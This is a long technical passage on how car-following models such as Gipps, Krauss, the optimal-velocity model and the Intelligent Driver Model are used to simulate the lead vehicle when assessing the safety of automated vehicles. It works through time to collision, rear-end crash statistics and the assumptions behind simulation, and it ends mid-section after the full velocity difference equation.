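# Car-following models as stand-ins for the lead vehicle in automated-driving safety assessment

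## Following another vehicle: the quantities and the safety question

A car-following model is an equation that gives a driver's acceleration from the driver's own speed, the gap to the vehicle in front, and that vehicle's speed. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers long used such equations mainly to simulate traffic flow. Developers and regulators of automated vehicles now also use them to test driving software in large numbers of simulated encounters, where the models control the other traffic, particularly the vehicle directly ahead.

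Three vehicles are travelling in one lane. The rear one is the automated vehicle under test. A computer system does all of its driving within set conditions, so nobody on board has to watch the road. Ahead of it is the lead vehicle, whose human driver is watching a third vehicle in front. When the front vehicle slows, the lead driver brakes, perhaps late and perhaps harder than necessary, and the automated vehicle has to respond. A car-following model can reproduce the lead driver's behaviour if the simulation includes the front vehicle. Many simulations leave it out and prescribe the lead vehicle's speed instead.

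### Gap, headway and time to collision

The gap is the distance from the automated vehicle's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same measure but calls it distance headway. Traffic engineers often measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the lead vehicle's length, so it helps to check which distance a published headway refers to.

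The time headway is the gap g divided by the automated vehicle's speed, which is how long the automated vehicle takes to reach the spot where the lead vehicle's rear bumper is now. The closing speed Δv is the automated vehicle's speed minus the lead vehicle's. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and it is defined only when the automated vehicle is faster. The required deceleration, Δv²/(2g), is the constant braking that would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out.

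Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h, or 56 mph) with 30 metres between them. The lead vehicle then brakes hard, at 6 m/s², until it stops. The automated vehicle does not react for the first second.

| Quantity | Formula | As braking starts | One second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle's speed | v | 25 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Lead vehicle's speed | u | 25 m/s | 19 m/s |
| Gap | g | 30 m | 27 m |
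| Time headway | g / v | 1.2 s | 1.08 s |
| Closing speed | Δv = v − u | 0 | 6 m/s |
| Time to collision | g / Δv | undefined | 4.5 s |
| Required deceleration | Δv² / (2g) | 0 | 0.67 m/s² |

The last figure, 0.67 m/s², is very light braking. It is too low here because the formula assumes that the lead vehicle will hold its speed of 19 m/s, but the lead vehicle is still braking and will stop about 30 metres further on. The automated vehicle therefore has roughly 57 metres in which to stop from 25 m/s, which requires a deceleration of 5.5 m/s², about eight times the figure in the table.

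If the automated vehicle starts braking at the one-second mark, also at 6 m/s², it stops with 5 metres to spare. If it waits another half second, it hits the lead vehicle at a closing speed of 9 m/s. When the two vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance the follower covers before it brakes. So the follower avoids contact only if its delay is shorter than its time headway, here 1.2 seconds.

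Moments like the start of this example, when time to collision does not exist and the required deceleration is zero, are common in ordinary traffic. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, Laughter (2026) examined 745,540 video frames of one vehicle following another on an expressway in Nanjing. The follower was no faster than its leader in 51.2% of them. Laughter then considered what would happen in each frame if the leader immediately braked at 6 m/s² and the follower continued unchanged for one second before braking equally hard. This led to a collision in 7.6% of the frames where the follower was no faster. A driver can therefore be following too closely to avoid a crash if the leader brakes hard, even when both standard measures indicate no danger. Because the braking is hypothetical and the site is a single merging section with a median speed of about 12 m/s, the 7.6% reflects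 how closely people follow there, not how often they crash.

### Who runs into whom

Rear-end crashes are the most common kind of crash on American roads but a fairly small share of the fatal ones. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts 1,748,481 rear-end crashes among 6,138,359 police-reported crashes, or 28.5%. They made up 27.2% of injury crashes and 7.2% of fatal crashes. About one rear-end crash in 650 was fatal, compared with one head-on crash in 41.

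The best evidence on who struck whom in crashes involving automated vehicles comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA and kept those serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have called the police. Waymo is the only operator that publishes its mileage, so a crash rate can be calculated only for Waymo. Between 2021 and 2024, its cars drove about 50 million miles with no driver aboard and ran into the vehicle ahead twice in two-vehicle crashes. Over the same distance, human drivers in the same urban areas would have done so about 22 times. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times.

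The rate of striking was 91% below the human rate, based on only two events, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 98% below. The rate of being struck was 40% below the human rate, with an interval that just includes no difference. Across all operators, including cars with a safety driver aboard, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 3 of 53 front-to-rear crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) examined a larger set of 1,493 crashes, and Teoh and colleagues judge its mix of crash types consistent with their own.

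Waymo reports more recent figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than its benchmark of 169 for human drivers over the same distance. At intersections, it reports 15 crashes against a benchmark of 404, a 96% reduction. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Waymo's published totals do not separate crashes in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which its car was hit. If the earlier pattern has held, most of the 88 were other drivers hitting the back of a Waymo, but that is an inference.

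The two roles are also linked. An automated vehicle that brakes very hard to avoid the lead vehicle gives the driver behind it less time to react, and some of the struck-from-behind crashes may have started that way. An assessor who looks only at the gap in front would overrate the safety of such a vehicle.

All of this evidence comes from city streets. The Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues studied did not use freeways, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. Some of the best-known failures at higher speeds involve partial automation, where the human driver is still responsible for watching the road, so these cars are not automated vehicles in the sense used here. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, looked into two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford using hands-free partial automation hit a stationary vehicle at highway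 speed. These crashes show that hitting something ahead at speed is still a problem for automated control.

### Why assessors simulate

Measuring a vehicle's safety by driving it and counting crashes takes a very large number of miles, because fatal crashes are rare. According to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles in 2024 and had 36,297 fatal crashes, or one for every 91 million miles. The 2023 figures give one fatal rear-end crash for about every 1.2 billion miles.

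To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles have no more of these crashes than human drivers do, a developer's fleet would need to cover about three times that distance, or 3.6 billion miles, without a single one. This is because the probability of seeing no crashes falls to about 5% only when three are expected. Waymo's entire driverless mileage is less than a tenth of that distance. Wang and colleagues cite a similar calculation, based on German data for fatal crashes of every type, which found that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that an automated vehicle is about twice as good as human drivers.

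Counting does work for more common events. According to Waymo, whether such a comparison is conclusive depends on the number of crashes in the smaller fleet and the size of the difference, and a difference of about 80% in injury crashes shows up clearly within its mileage. But that evidence arrived after the cars were already carrying passengers, and someone has to decide beforehand whether to allow that. Wang and colleagues point out that large-scale road testing of an unproven system may itself put other people at unreasonable risk. Software updates add another difficulty because, strictly speaking, a crash record applies only to the version that produced it. A developer choosing between two braking strategies this month cannot wait for a fleet to drive 50 million miles and record two crashes.

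### What a simulation run contains

A run starts from an initial state, which consists of each vehicle's speed, the distance between them, and any other relevant conditions, such as a wet road. Wang and colleagues list four ways of choosing it, following P.E.A.R.S., a consortium that works on common methods for this kind of simulation. An assessor can replay a recorded event unchanged or with altered starting values. The assessor can also use many recordings to work out how speeds and gaps are distributed, then either pick a few representative cases or draw a large number at random. Cases drawn at random have no recorded trajectory for the surrounding vehicles, so a model has to supply one.

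The simulator then advances in small steps, say a tenth of a second each. At every step it moves the lead vehicle and gives the system under test whatever its sensors would have picked up. The system answers with an acceleration a, and the simulator updates the automated vehicle's speed and the gap:

v(t + Δt) = v(t) + a(t) · Δt

g(t + Δt) = g(t) + [u(t) − v(t)] · Δt

As before, u is the lead vehicle's speed. The system under test may be the complete driving software or a simplified version of it. A result from the simplified version applies only to that version until someone shows that the two behave alike.

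The simplest outcome to record from a run is whether the vehicles touched and, if so, at what closing speed. Most runs end without contact, so assessors also record surrogate safety measures, which are numbers, such as the lowest time to collision, that they use to judge risk when no crash has occurred. Singh and colleagues applied 33 of these measures, in 51 variants, to recordings of normal highway driving and of crashes and near misses. They scored how far each pair agreed, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and the average was 0.65. Two assessors using different measures could therefore disagree about which runs were dangerous, even if neither had made a mistake.

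### Four things an assessor may want to conclude

The same simulator can serve quite different claims, and the claims differ in how much they need from the simulated lead vehicle.

The most limited safety claim is that the automated vehicle passes a specified test. For example, both vehicles travel at 25 m/s with a 30-metre gap, the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² to a standstill, and the automated vehicle passes if it avoids a collision. Anyone can repeat the test and check the result. But the result applies only to that manoeuvre, and the assessor needs a further argument to draw conclusions about safety on the road.

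A developer more often wants to know whether design A is safer than design B. The developer tests both on the same set of cases and compares how often or how severely they crash, which doesn't require knowing the true crash rate of either. But the ranking can depend on the cases. If A reacts late but brakes hard while B reacts early and brakes gently, A may rank as safer when lead vehicles make emergency stops, and B when they only slow down.

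Some standards express safety targets as crash rates. Wang and colleagues note that the international standard ISO 21448 describes the validation target as accidents per kilometre, and that a 2022 EU regulation uses accidents per hour so that speed does not distort the figure. To estimate such a rate from simulation, an assessor has to know both what happens when a lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and how often lead vehicles brake that hard, from what speeds and at what gaps. If the simulated drivers brake hard twice as often as real ones, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be roughly double what it should be.

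The remaining claim is that no crash occurs within stated limits. In the simplified example, one can prove this with algebra. Suppose the two vehicles start at equal speeds with a time headway of more than 1.2 seconds, the lead vehicle never brakes harder than 6 m/s², and the automated vehicle always responds within 1.2 seconds by braking at 6 m/s² to a stop. The automated vehicle then never reaches the lead vehicle, however the lead driver behaves within those limits. For real driving software there is usually no such proof, so assessors search the permitted range for a counterexample, and a single one would disprove the claim.

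UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, has a related structure and requires the automated vehicle to do at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. As Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, assessors first use recorded traffic to set the range of reasonably foreseeable situations. They then simulate a model of the careful driver across that range to see which collisions such a driver would avoid, and require the automated vehicle to avoid them too.

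## What it means for a model to stand in for the lead vehicle

The careful driver in Regulation No. 157 is following another vehicle, as is every driver that a car-following model describes. An assessor who uses such a model for the lead vehicle is applying it to a vehicle that, in many simulations, has nothing to follow.

### Supplying the missing input

A general form of the equation makes the difficulty plain. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, a review of the physics of traffic, gives one that looks like this when applied to a lead vehicle with speed u:

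du/dt = (u₀ + ξ − u) / τ + f

The driver's desired speed is u₀, and ξ is a random fluctuation around it. The time constant τ sets how slowly the driver adjusts. The last term, f, is the braking that the vehicle ahead causes. It is zero or negative and depends on the driver's own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. According to the review, the vehicle ahead is the main influence on how people drive.

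On an empty road, f is zero. If the desired speed u₀ also stays constant and ξ adds no fluctuations, the lead vehicle settles at u₀ and never brakes, which makes the test very easy. To make the lead vehicle brake, the assessor has to change f, u₀ or ξ.

Using a car-following model as the lead vehicle means adding a third vehicle in front for it to follow. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Nonlocal Flow Modeling of Connected Automated Vehicles*, Zhao and Yu (2025) used a longer version of this arrangement in a driving simulator. Each participant drove behind a line of three simulated cars. In the fastest runs, the front car travelled at 70 km/h, braked at 5.5 m/s² for three seconds, recovered, and later braked at 7.5 m/s². The other two simulated cars each followed the one ahead. An assessor could replace the participant with an automated vehicle, or take the front car's motion from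 a recording.

The front car still needs a script or a recording, so the missing input has only shifted from the lead vehicle to the front car. The lead vehicle now brakes as a real one does, after a delay and by an amount that depends on its gap to the front car. But the assessor no longer sets the lead vehicle's braking directly. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², the lead vehicle may brake harder or more gently.

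Lowering the desired speed u₀ makes the lead vehicle brake without adding another vehicle, but the braking weakens as the lead vehicle slows. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s and the assessor sets u₀ to zero. With τ at about 4.2 seconds, it starts braking at 6 m/s² and takes about 104 metres to stop. Constant braking at 6 m/s² would take 52 metres. An automated vehicle that coped with the weakening braking could still hit a lead vehicle that braked at the constant rate.

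Random fluctuation has the opposite weakness of hardly ever producing an emergency stop. With the same τ, a fluctuation of 2 m/s in the desired speed changes the acceleration by only about 0.5 m/s², which makes the lead vehicle look naturally unsteady.

### Four kinds of lead-vehicle surrogate

A lead-vehicle surrogate is whatever moves the simulated lead vehicle in place of a real driver. It does not have to be a car-following model. The four main kinds differ in what determines the vehicle's motion.

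The assessor fixes the speed profile of a *scripted* surrogate before the run. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) treats the lead driver as a function that takes the current state of both vehicles and returns an action. In some standard tests of automatic emergency braking, that function returns −6 m/s² for every state, so the lead vehicle brakes the same way whether the follower is 5 metres behind or 50.

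A *replayed* surrogate repeats a recorded trajectory. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains driving software in a simulator where all the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, whatever the software does. The training compares the software's driving with the recorded driver's, and this comparison would be meaningless if the other vehicles behaved differently. *DriveE2E* (2025), a test environment that also replays traffic, lists realism and repeatability as the advantages of replay, and the fact that the other vehicles don't react as the limitation.

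A *random* surrogate draws its motion from a probability distribution during the run. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), the lead vehicle's next acceleration depends on its current acceleration and speed plus a random term. The equation does not include the vehicle ahead of the lead vehicle or the one behind it.

A *reactive* surrogate moves in response to other simulated vehicles. The driving-software benchmark nuPlan can control surrounding traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a widely used car-following model from 2000. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM with a learned model and scored the same drivers in both kinds of traffic. A replay of the recorded human driver scored 75.9 among IDM vehicles and 94.3 among learned ones. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 91.6 and 90.6, so it beat the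 human replay only in IDM traffic. These scores come from whole traffic scenes with turns and lane changes, which the IDM cannot reproduce because it only controls speed along a lane. The choice of model may matter less for a lead vehicle that stays in its lane.

Calling an IDM lead vehicle "reactive" can mislead, because it reacts to the vehicle in front of it but the standard equation has no term for the vehicle behind. If the automated vehicle closes to within 5 metres, the IDM lead vehicle responds no more than a scripted one would. In their survey, Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between driver models that produce human-like trajectories and those that interact properly with surrounding vehicles, and warn that a well-calibrated model may do only the former.

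### Other roles for the same equations

Papers on automated-vehicle safety also use driver models for vehicles other than the lead vehicle, and a model that suits one role may be wrong for another.

One such role is the human reference driver, whose performance the automated vehicle has to match. Wang and colleagues report that developers set the parameters of one reference model in Regulation No. 157 using emergency braking by trained drivers. In *Towards Modeling Driver Performance Within Crash-Relevant Scenarios as Virtual Reference*, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues built another reference model from a simulator study in which a vehicle crossed in front of 24 participants. In the same scenario, the model crashed about as often as the participants had. They caution that their sample cannot serve as a general reference, partly because of the participants' ages. A careful, skilled driver is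 a sensible standard for an automated vehicle to meet, but a simulation in which every lead driver is careful and skilled leaves out the late, hard braking that makes real lead drivers difficult to follow.

A car-following model can also stand in for the automated vehicle. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) tested two versions of the IDM, with different parameters, in lead-vehicle braking tests. The version it rated safer overall performed worse at short following distances, and this weakness was more pronounced in the braking tests than in gentler simulated traffic. In this role the model follows another vehicle, as it was designed to, so it has all the input it needs. However, the result applies to real driving software only if that software brakes in the same way as the IDM.

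In the remaining position, behind the automated vehicle, the model represents a human driver who may run into it. The modeled driver has to react to the automated vehicle, because a driver replayed from a recording would hit it whenever it slowed earlier than the vehicle ahead had in the recording.

### Three meanings of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" causes a similar confusion. It can refer to the lead-vehicle surrogate, a surrogate safety measure such as time to collision, or a surrogate model, which is a statistical approximation that predicts the result of a simulation without running it.

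Wang, Yu and colleagues use all three in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2022), though they apply the word only to the safety measure and the statistical model. In their simulation, three vehicles travel in a line at the same speed. The one in front brakes at a fixed rate, supposedly because of congestion or a braking vehicle further ahead, neither of which is simulated. The IDM controls both the automated vehicle in the middle and the human-driven vehicle at the back. Forty values each for the initial speed, the front gap and the braking rate give 64,000 possible scenarios.

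The researchers wanted to find the boundary between scenarios that end in a collision and those that don't, without simulating them all. They ran 640 scenarios and trained a small neural network to predict the lowest time to collision. They then added three more batches of 640, concentrating on regions where the network's predictions were poor or the results varied widely. Next, they searched from 640 random starting points, moving step by step towards lower predicted times until they crossed from no collision to collision. They fitted a smooth surface through the crossing points and used it as the boundary.

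In a check against simulation results for the whole set, the boundary correctly classified 97.42% of the scenarios that ended in a collision and wrongly flagged 0.29% of those that did not. The network needed only 2,560 runs, or 4% of the total.

These percentages measure how well the boundary reproduces the simulator's results, not whether real drivers brake like the scripted vehicle in front. If that vehicle's braking is unrealistic, even a perfect approximation will reproduce the unrealistic results. The study also takes the lowest time to collision across both pairs of vehicles, so some of the "collisions" may be the human driver at the back hitting the automated vehicle. Those would depend on how well the IDM represents that driver.

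### When the vehicle behind makes a difference

Whether the lead vehicle is scripted, replayed, random or reactive in the usual way, assessors assume that the automated vehicle's behaviour does not affect it. If this is true, they can generate the lead vehicle's motion first and then test any number of automated vehicles behind it.

The argument depends on two causal assumptions, that the lead driver responds only to the road and traffic ahead and that the automated vehicle does not affect that traffic. An assessor who wants to estimate how often something happens must also assume that the recorded drivers are representative of those an automated vehicle would follow, in the same situations and at the same gaps.

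In steady following, replaying the lead vehicle's recorded motion is fairly safe, because the lead driver's view ahead is the same whether the automated vehicle follows at 30 metres or 40. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that replay produced many collisions when the automated vehicle departed from its recorded behaviour, and that learned traffic models greatly reduced them. But how to interpret such a collision depends largely on where the other vehicle is. If a replayed vehicle hits the automated one from behind, the replay may be at fault, since a real driver would probably have braked. A collision with a replayed lead vehicle is different, because the automated vehicle has failed to stop behind a vehicle that moved as a real driver drove it.

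*ReactSim-Bench* also found that the models that match recordings most closely are not always the best at reacting. Of two learned models, SMART and CATK, CATK matched the recordings more closely but did slightly worse when the automated vehicle did something not in the recordings. A good match to recorded traffic is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond properly to a new kind of follower.

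In *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of German motorway traffic to test whether drivers respond to the vehicle behind them. They compared drivers whose follower was at most one second behind with drivers whose follower was at least three seconds behind. For a fair comparison, they selected 81 pairs in which the vehicles ahead of the two drivers had similar speed profiles. Tailgated drivers kept an average of 2.48 seconds from the vehicle in front, and the others 3.67 seconds. Speed varied by almost the same amount in both groups, with standard deviations of 1.16 and 1.17 m/s.

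The speed result supports independence, because the automated vehicle has to respond to the lead vehicle's speed. The headway result counts against independence, since a lead driver with less room in front may have to brake harder when traffic slows. The size of the effect is uncertain because one driver in the comparison group averaged 27.9 seconds, and without that driver the group's average would be about 3.4 seconds. The matching also doesn't rule out a common cause, as dense traffic could shorten the gaps ahead of and behind a driver at once.

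Zhao and Yu tested cause and effect more directly in a simulator experiment, because the vehicle behind sped up towards the participant by design. They then fitted a model in which the driver's acceleration depends partly on the speeds of the vehicles in front and behind. The fitted weights were 0.789 for the difference from the leader's speed and 0.092 for the difference from the follower's. So a follower approaching at 5 m/s adds about 0.5 m/s² to the driver's acceleration, while a leader travelling 5 m/s slower reduces it by about 3.9 m/s². The follower's small effect makes the automated vehicle's task easier, since the lead vehicle pulls away. But the equation includes the follower only when it is the faster vehicle, and only as a reason to speed up, so it cannot represent a driver who brakes to punish a tailgater.

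When the lead vehicle has just cut in, its driver chose the gap while looking at the vehicle that would be behind. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) extracted such manoeuvres from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings by Waymo's cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in the 706 cases where a human driver moved in front of the Waymo, and 9.57 metres in the 3,172 cases where a human driver moved in front of another human driver. The difference remained when only cases at similar speeds were compared (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

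A simulation that draws its gaps from human traffic would start a typical cut-in about two metres too far away. At the typical speeds in the study, two metres is about 0.16 seconds of headway out of roughly 0.6, a large share of the time the automated vehicle has to react if the new lead vehicle brakes hard.

The evidence on whether cut-ins are riskier in front of the Waymo is mixed, though. The most extreme cut-ins were less common there, with gaps under 5 metres making up 9.1% of cases, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking at that moment. The median car was about 1.9 m/s faster, enough to widen the gap by two metres in about one second. Some drivers brake after moving over, however. In one event described by Alhuraish and colleagues, the gap fell from 7.6 to 5.0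 metres and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds.

There are reasons to treat the exact figures with care. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymos may create the opportunities other drivers take by leaving more room. They also report a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance during the lane change, more than the 7.58 metres at entry, even though the smallest distance can't exceed the distance at entry. The dataset also has problems. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared it with separate recordings from Phoenix of cars moving off at a green light. In those recordings, the automated vehicles followed about two seconds behind the car ahead, a shorter gap than any in the Waymo dataset, though the Phoenix sample had no more than ten such cases.

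In dense traffic, the automated vehicle can influence the traffic ahead of the lead vehicle even if the lead driver doesn't react to the vehicle behind. A driver stuck behind a slow automated vehicle may pass it and cut in ahead of the lead vehicle, which then has to brake, or cut in directly in front of the automated vehicle and become the new lead vehicle. Zhao and colleagues excluded such events from the data for their random surrogate by keeping only stretches of more than 50 seconds in which nobody cut in or changed lanes. Their lead vehicle therefore represents undisturbed following, and an assessor would have to model interruptions separately.

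Traffic density also creates a statistical problem, even if the follower does not influence the lead vehicle. Short gaps and hard braking tend to occur together because congestion causes both. In an extreme case, a fifth of all driving might be in dense traffic, where every gap is short, with no short gaps or hard braking anywhere else. Every lead vehicle that brakes hard would then have a close follower. A simulation that draws the gap and the braking separately would give it a close follower only one time in five, and would badly underestimate the number of crashes.

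### Whether people drive differently around automated vehicles

Besides cut-ins, most of the evidence that people treat automated vehicles differently concerns drivers behind one. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews several field experiments, including one with nine drivers and one with 18. In the 18-driver experiment, by Soni and colleagues, people accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around an automated vehicle, although their car-following did not differ significantly. In another experiment, people responded differently to the automated vehicle only when they could recognise it by sight. An analysis of ordinary traffic recordings found shorter and less variable headways behind automated vehicles than behind human drivers.

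Some apparent changes in behaviour may come from a change in who follows whom. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator while the share of automated trucks in the surrounding traffic rose from 20% to 80%. Time spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of all following time. This happened because participants were behind a truck more often (48% of the time, up from 8%) and left more room behind trucks. Behind any given type of vehicle, they followed as they had before. The same could happen ahead of an automated vehicle. If impatient drivers overtake it and patient ones don't, the mix of lead drivers changes even if no individual drives differently.

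None of these studies measured how people drive when an automated vehicle is following them in ordinary traffic. The closest simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), found that people's driving differed significantly depending on whether an automated vehicle yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. It is therefore unsafe to assume that drivers ignore an automated vehicle they are interacting with, but this finding is little evidence of how they behave when one is just following them.

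People in front of Waymo vehicles have also reportedly interfered with them on purpose. PowerNation's *Man Gets Arrested After Brake-Checking Self-Driving Van, Crash* reports that after a test van ran into a car near Phoenix, the car's driver told police he was "brake-checking the Waymo." A human was driving the van at the time. Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) describes laughing cyclists who held up a Waymo by weaving in and out of its lane. These incidents show that the identity of the vehicle behind can matter to some road users, but not how often it does.

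Researchers could test the assumption that lead drivers behave independently of the vehicle behind them by comparing lead drivers followed by automated vehicles with those followed by humans, in the same traffic and at similar gaps. Automated vehicles already collect half of the data, since their sensors record the car ahead. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for independence in ordinary following rests on the small effects that human followers have, and on the expectation that an automated vehicle keeping a steady distance puts less pressure on the driver ahead than a tailgater does.

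## Acceleration and headway: how the main models work

If lead drivers respond mainly to the vehicle in front of them, a simulated lead vehicle can be no more realistic than the equation that determines how it brakes in response to events ahead. Researchers have published many such equations since the 1950s, but most belong to a few families. An automated vehicle behind is affected mainly by how closely the modelled driver follows the vehicle ahead, and by how soon and how hard that driver can brake.

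The symbols v, u, g and Δv keep their earlier meanings but now apply one vehicle further forward, so v is the speed of the modelled driver (here the lead driver) and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead (the front car). The steady gap is the gap at which the driver holds a constant speed behind a vehicle travelling at the same speed. Several models share these parameters: a standstill gap s₀, a reaction time R, a desired time headway T, a desired speed v₀ and a planned braking rate b.

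The figures at 25 m/s assume s₀ = 2 m, R = 1 s, T = 1.5 s and v₀ = 33.3 m/s. The Wiedemann model has its own parameters, described below.

| Model | Steady gap | At 25 m/s | Hardest braking | Reaction delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazis-Herman-Rothery | any | any | no limit as the gap closes | yes, R |
| Gipps | s₀ + 1.5vR | 39.5 m | about b if the vehicle ahead brakes as expected, otherwise more | yes, R |
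| Krauss | s₀ + vR | 27 m | as for Gipps | yes, R |
| Optimal velocity | s₀ + vT | 39.5 m | v/τ | none, but slow adjustment (τ) |
| Full velocity difference | s₀ + vT | 39.5 m | v/τ + λv | none |
| Wiedemann 99 | a range | 23 to 27 m | the maximum set for the vehicle | none fixed; the driver waits for a threshold |
| Intelligent Driver Model | (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴) | 48 m | no limit | none |
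| Linear cruise control | vT | 37.5 m | a limit the designer sets | yes, system lag |

### Responding to a speed difference

The oldest family came out of the General Motors research laboratory in the late 1950s. It treats driving as stimulus and response, with the closing speed as the stimulus. The general form is the Gazis-Herman-Rothery equation, in which λ, m and l are numbers fitted to data:

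acceleration at time t + R = −λ · vᵐ · Δv / gˡ

When the two vehicles travel at the same speed, Δv is zero and so is the acceleration, whatever the gap. If both cars were travelling at 25 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the modelled driver would stay at that distance indefinitely. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing list this among the model's faults, along with the lack of a desired speed on an empty road.

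The gap therefore depends on the gap the driver started with. When m = 0 and l = 1, and the delay is ignored, the equation becomes dv/dt = λ · (dg/dt) / g, because the gap shrinks at the rate Δv. The change in speed then equals λ times the change in the logarithm of the gap. With λ = 20 m/s, a driver who slows from 25 to 15 m/s ends up with 61% of the original gap, so a gap of 48 metres shrinks to 29 and a gap of 10 metres shrinks to 6. An assessor using this equation for a lead vehicle has to take the starting gap from data, because the equation does not correct a bad one.

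### Leaving enough room to stop

Gipps' model of 1981 starts from a safety rule. The driver picks a speed from which it would still be possible to stop if the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill. Call the new speed w. The driver covers (v + w)R/2 during the reaction time, allows a further wR/2 as a margin, and then needs w²/(2b) to brake. The available room is the gap, less s₀, plus the distance the vehicle ahead needs to stop, u²/(2b̂), where b̂ is the driver's guess at how hard that vehicle will brake. Setting the two distances equal and solving for w gives

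w = −bR + √( b²R² + b · [2(g − s₀) − vR + u²/b̂] )

The driver adopts the lower of this speed and the speed that normal acceleration towards v₀ allows, which the model limits to v + 2.5aR(1 − v/v₀)√(0.025 + v/v₀), where a is the maximum acceleration. In steady following, w, v and u are equal. If b and b̂ are also equal, most of the terms cancel, leaving g = s₀ + 1.5vR.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Car-Following Models*, note that some combinations of b and b̂, the driver's guess at the leader's braking, can lead to collisions. When the two differ, the steady gap changes by (v²/2)(1/b − 1/b̂). At 25 m/s, a driver who plans to brake at 3 m/s² and expects only 2 m/s² from the vehicle ahead would have a steady gap 52 metres shorter than the usual 39.5 metres. This makes the steady gap negative, so the driver keeps closing in until the vehicles touch.

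b also doesn't cap braking. Suppose b and b̂ are both 2 m/s², the driver is at the steady gap of 39.5 metres, and the vehicle ahead is suddenly 10 m/s slower. The formula gives a next speed of 16.1 m/s, so the driver brakes at nearly 9 m/s² for a second.

The Krauss model is a close relative, with a simpler formula for the safe speed:

safe speed = u + (g − s₀ − uR) / ( (v + u)/(2b) + R )

The model assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than b and that the follower can also brake at b, as Jost and Nagel (2002) explain in *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models*. Mathematicians have proved that the model never produces a crash if the random slowing in the full version is left out and time steps are no longer than the reaction time. Jost and Nagel's suggested calibration sets b at 4.5 m/s², so the proof would no longer apply if the front car braked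 at 6 m/s². *Measuring Impact of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput* (2016) reports that SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, includes a version of this model.

### Choosing a speed to suit the gap

Optimal-velocity models assume that each gap has a suitable speed V(g), and that the driver drifts towards it over a time τ:

dv/dt = (V(g) − v) / τ

The simplest choice of V is a straight line, (g − s₀)/T, capped at the desired speed v₀. The steady gap is then s₀ + vT. Many researchers use a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

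The equation omits closing speed, which is a serious weakness in emergencies. If the front car suddenly becomes 10 m/s slower, the driver does not react at first because the gap has not yet changed. The only remedy is a very short τ. Treiber and colleagues report that, for typical parameters, the model avoids crashes only if τ is below 0.9 seconds, whereas realistic values run from about 10 seconds in cities to 40 on motorways. *Generalized Force Model of Traffic Dynamics* fitted the model to measured car-following data and got τ = 1.17 seconds. The fitted driver accelerated too hard, and when approaching a stationary car reacted too late, braked unrealistically hard and still hit it.

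The full velocity difference model repairs this by adding a response to closing speed:

dv/dt = (V(g) − v) / τ − λ · Δv

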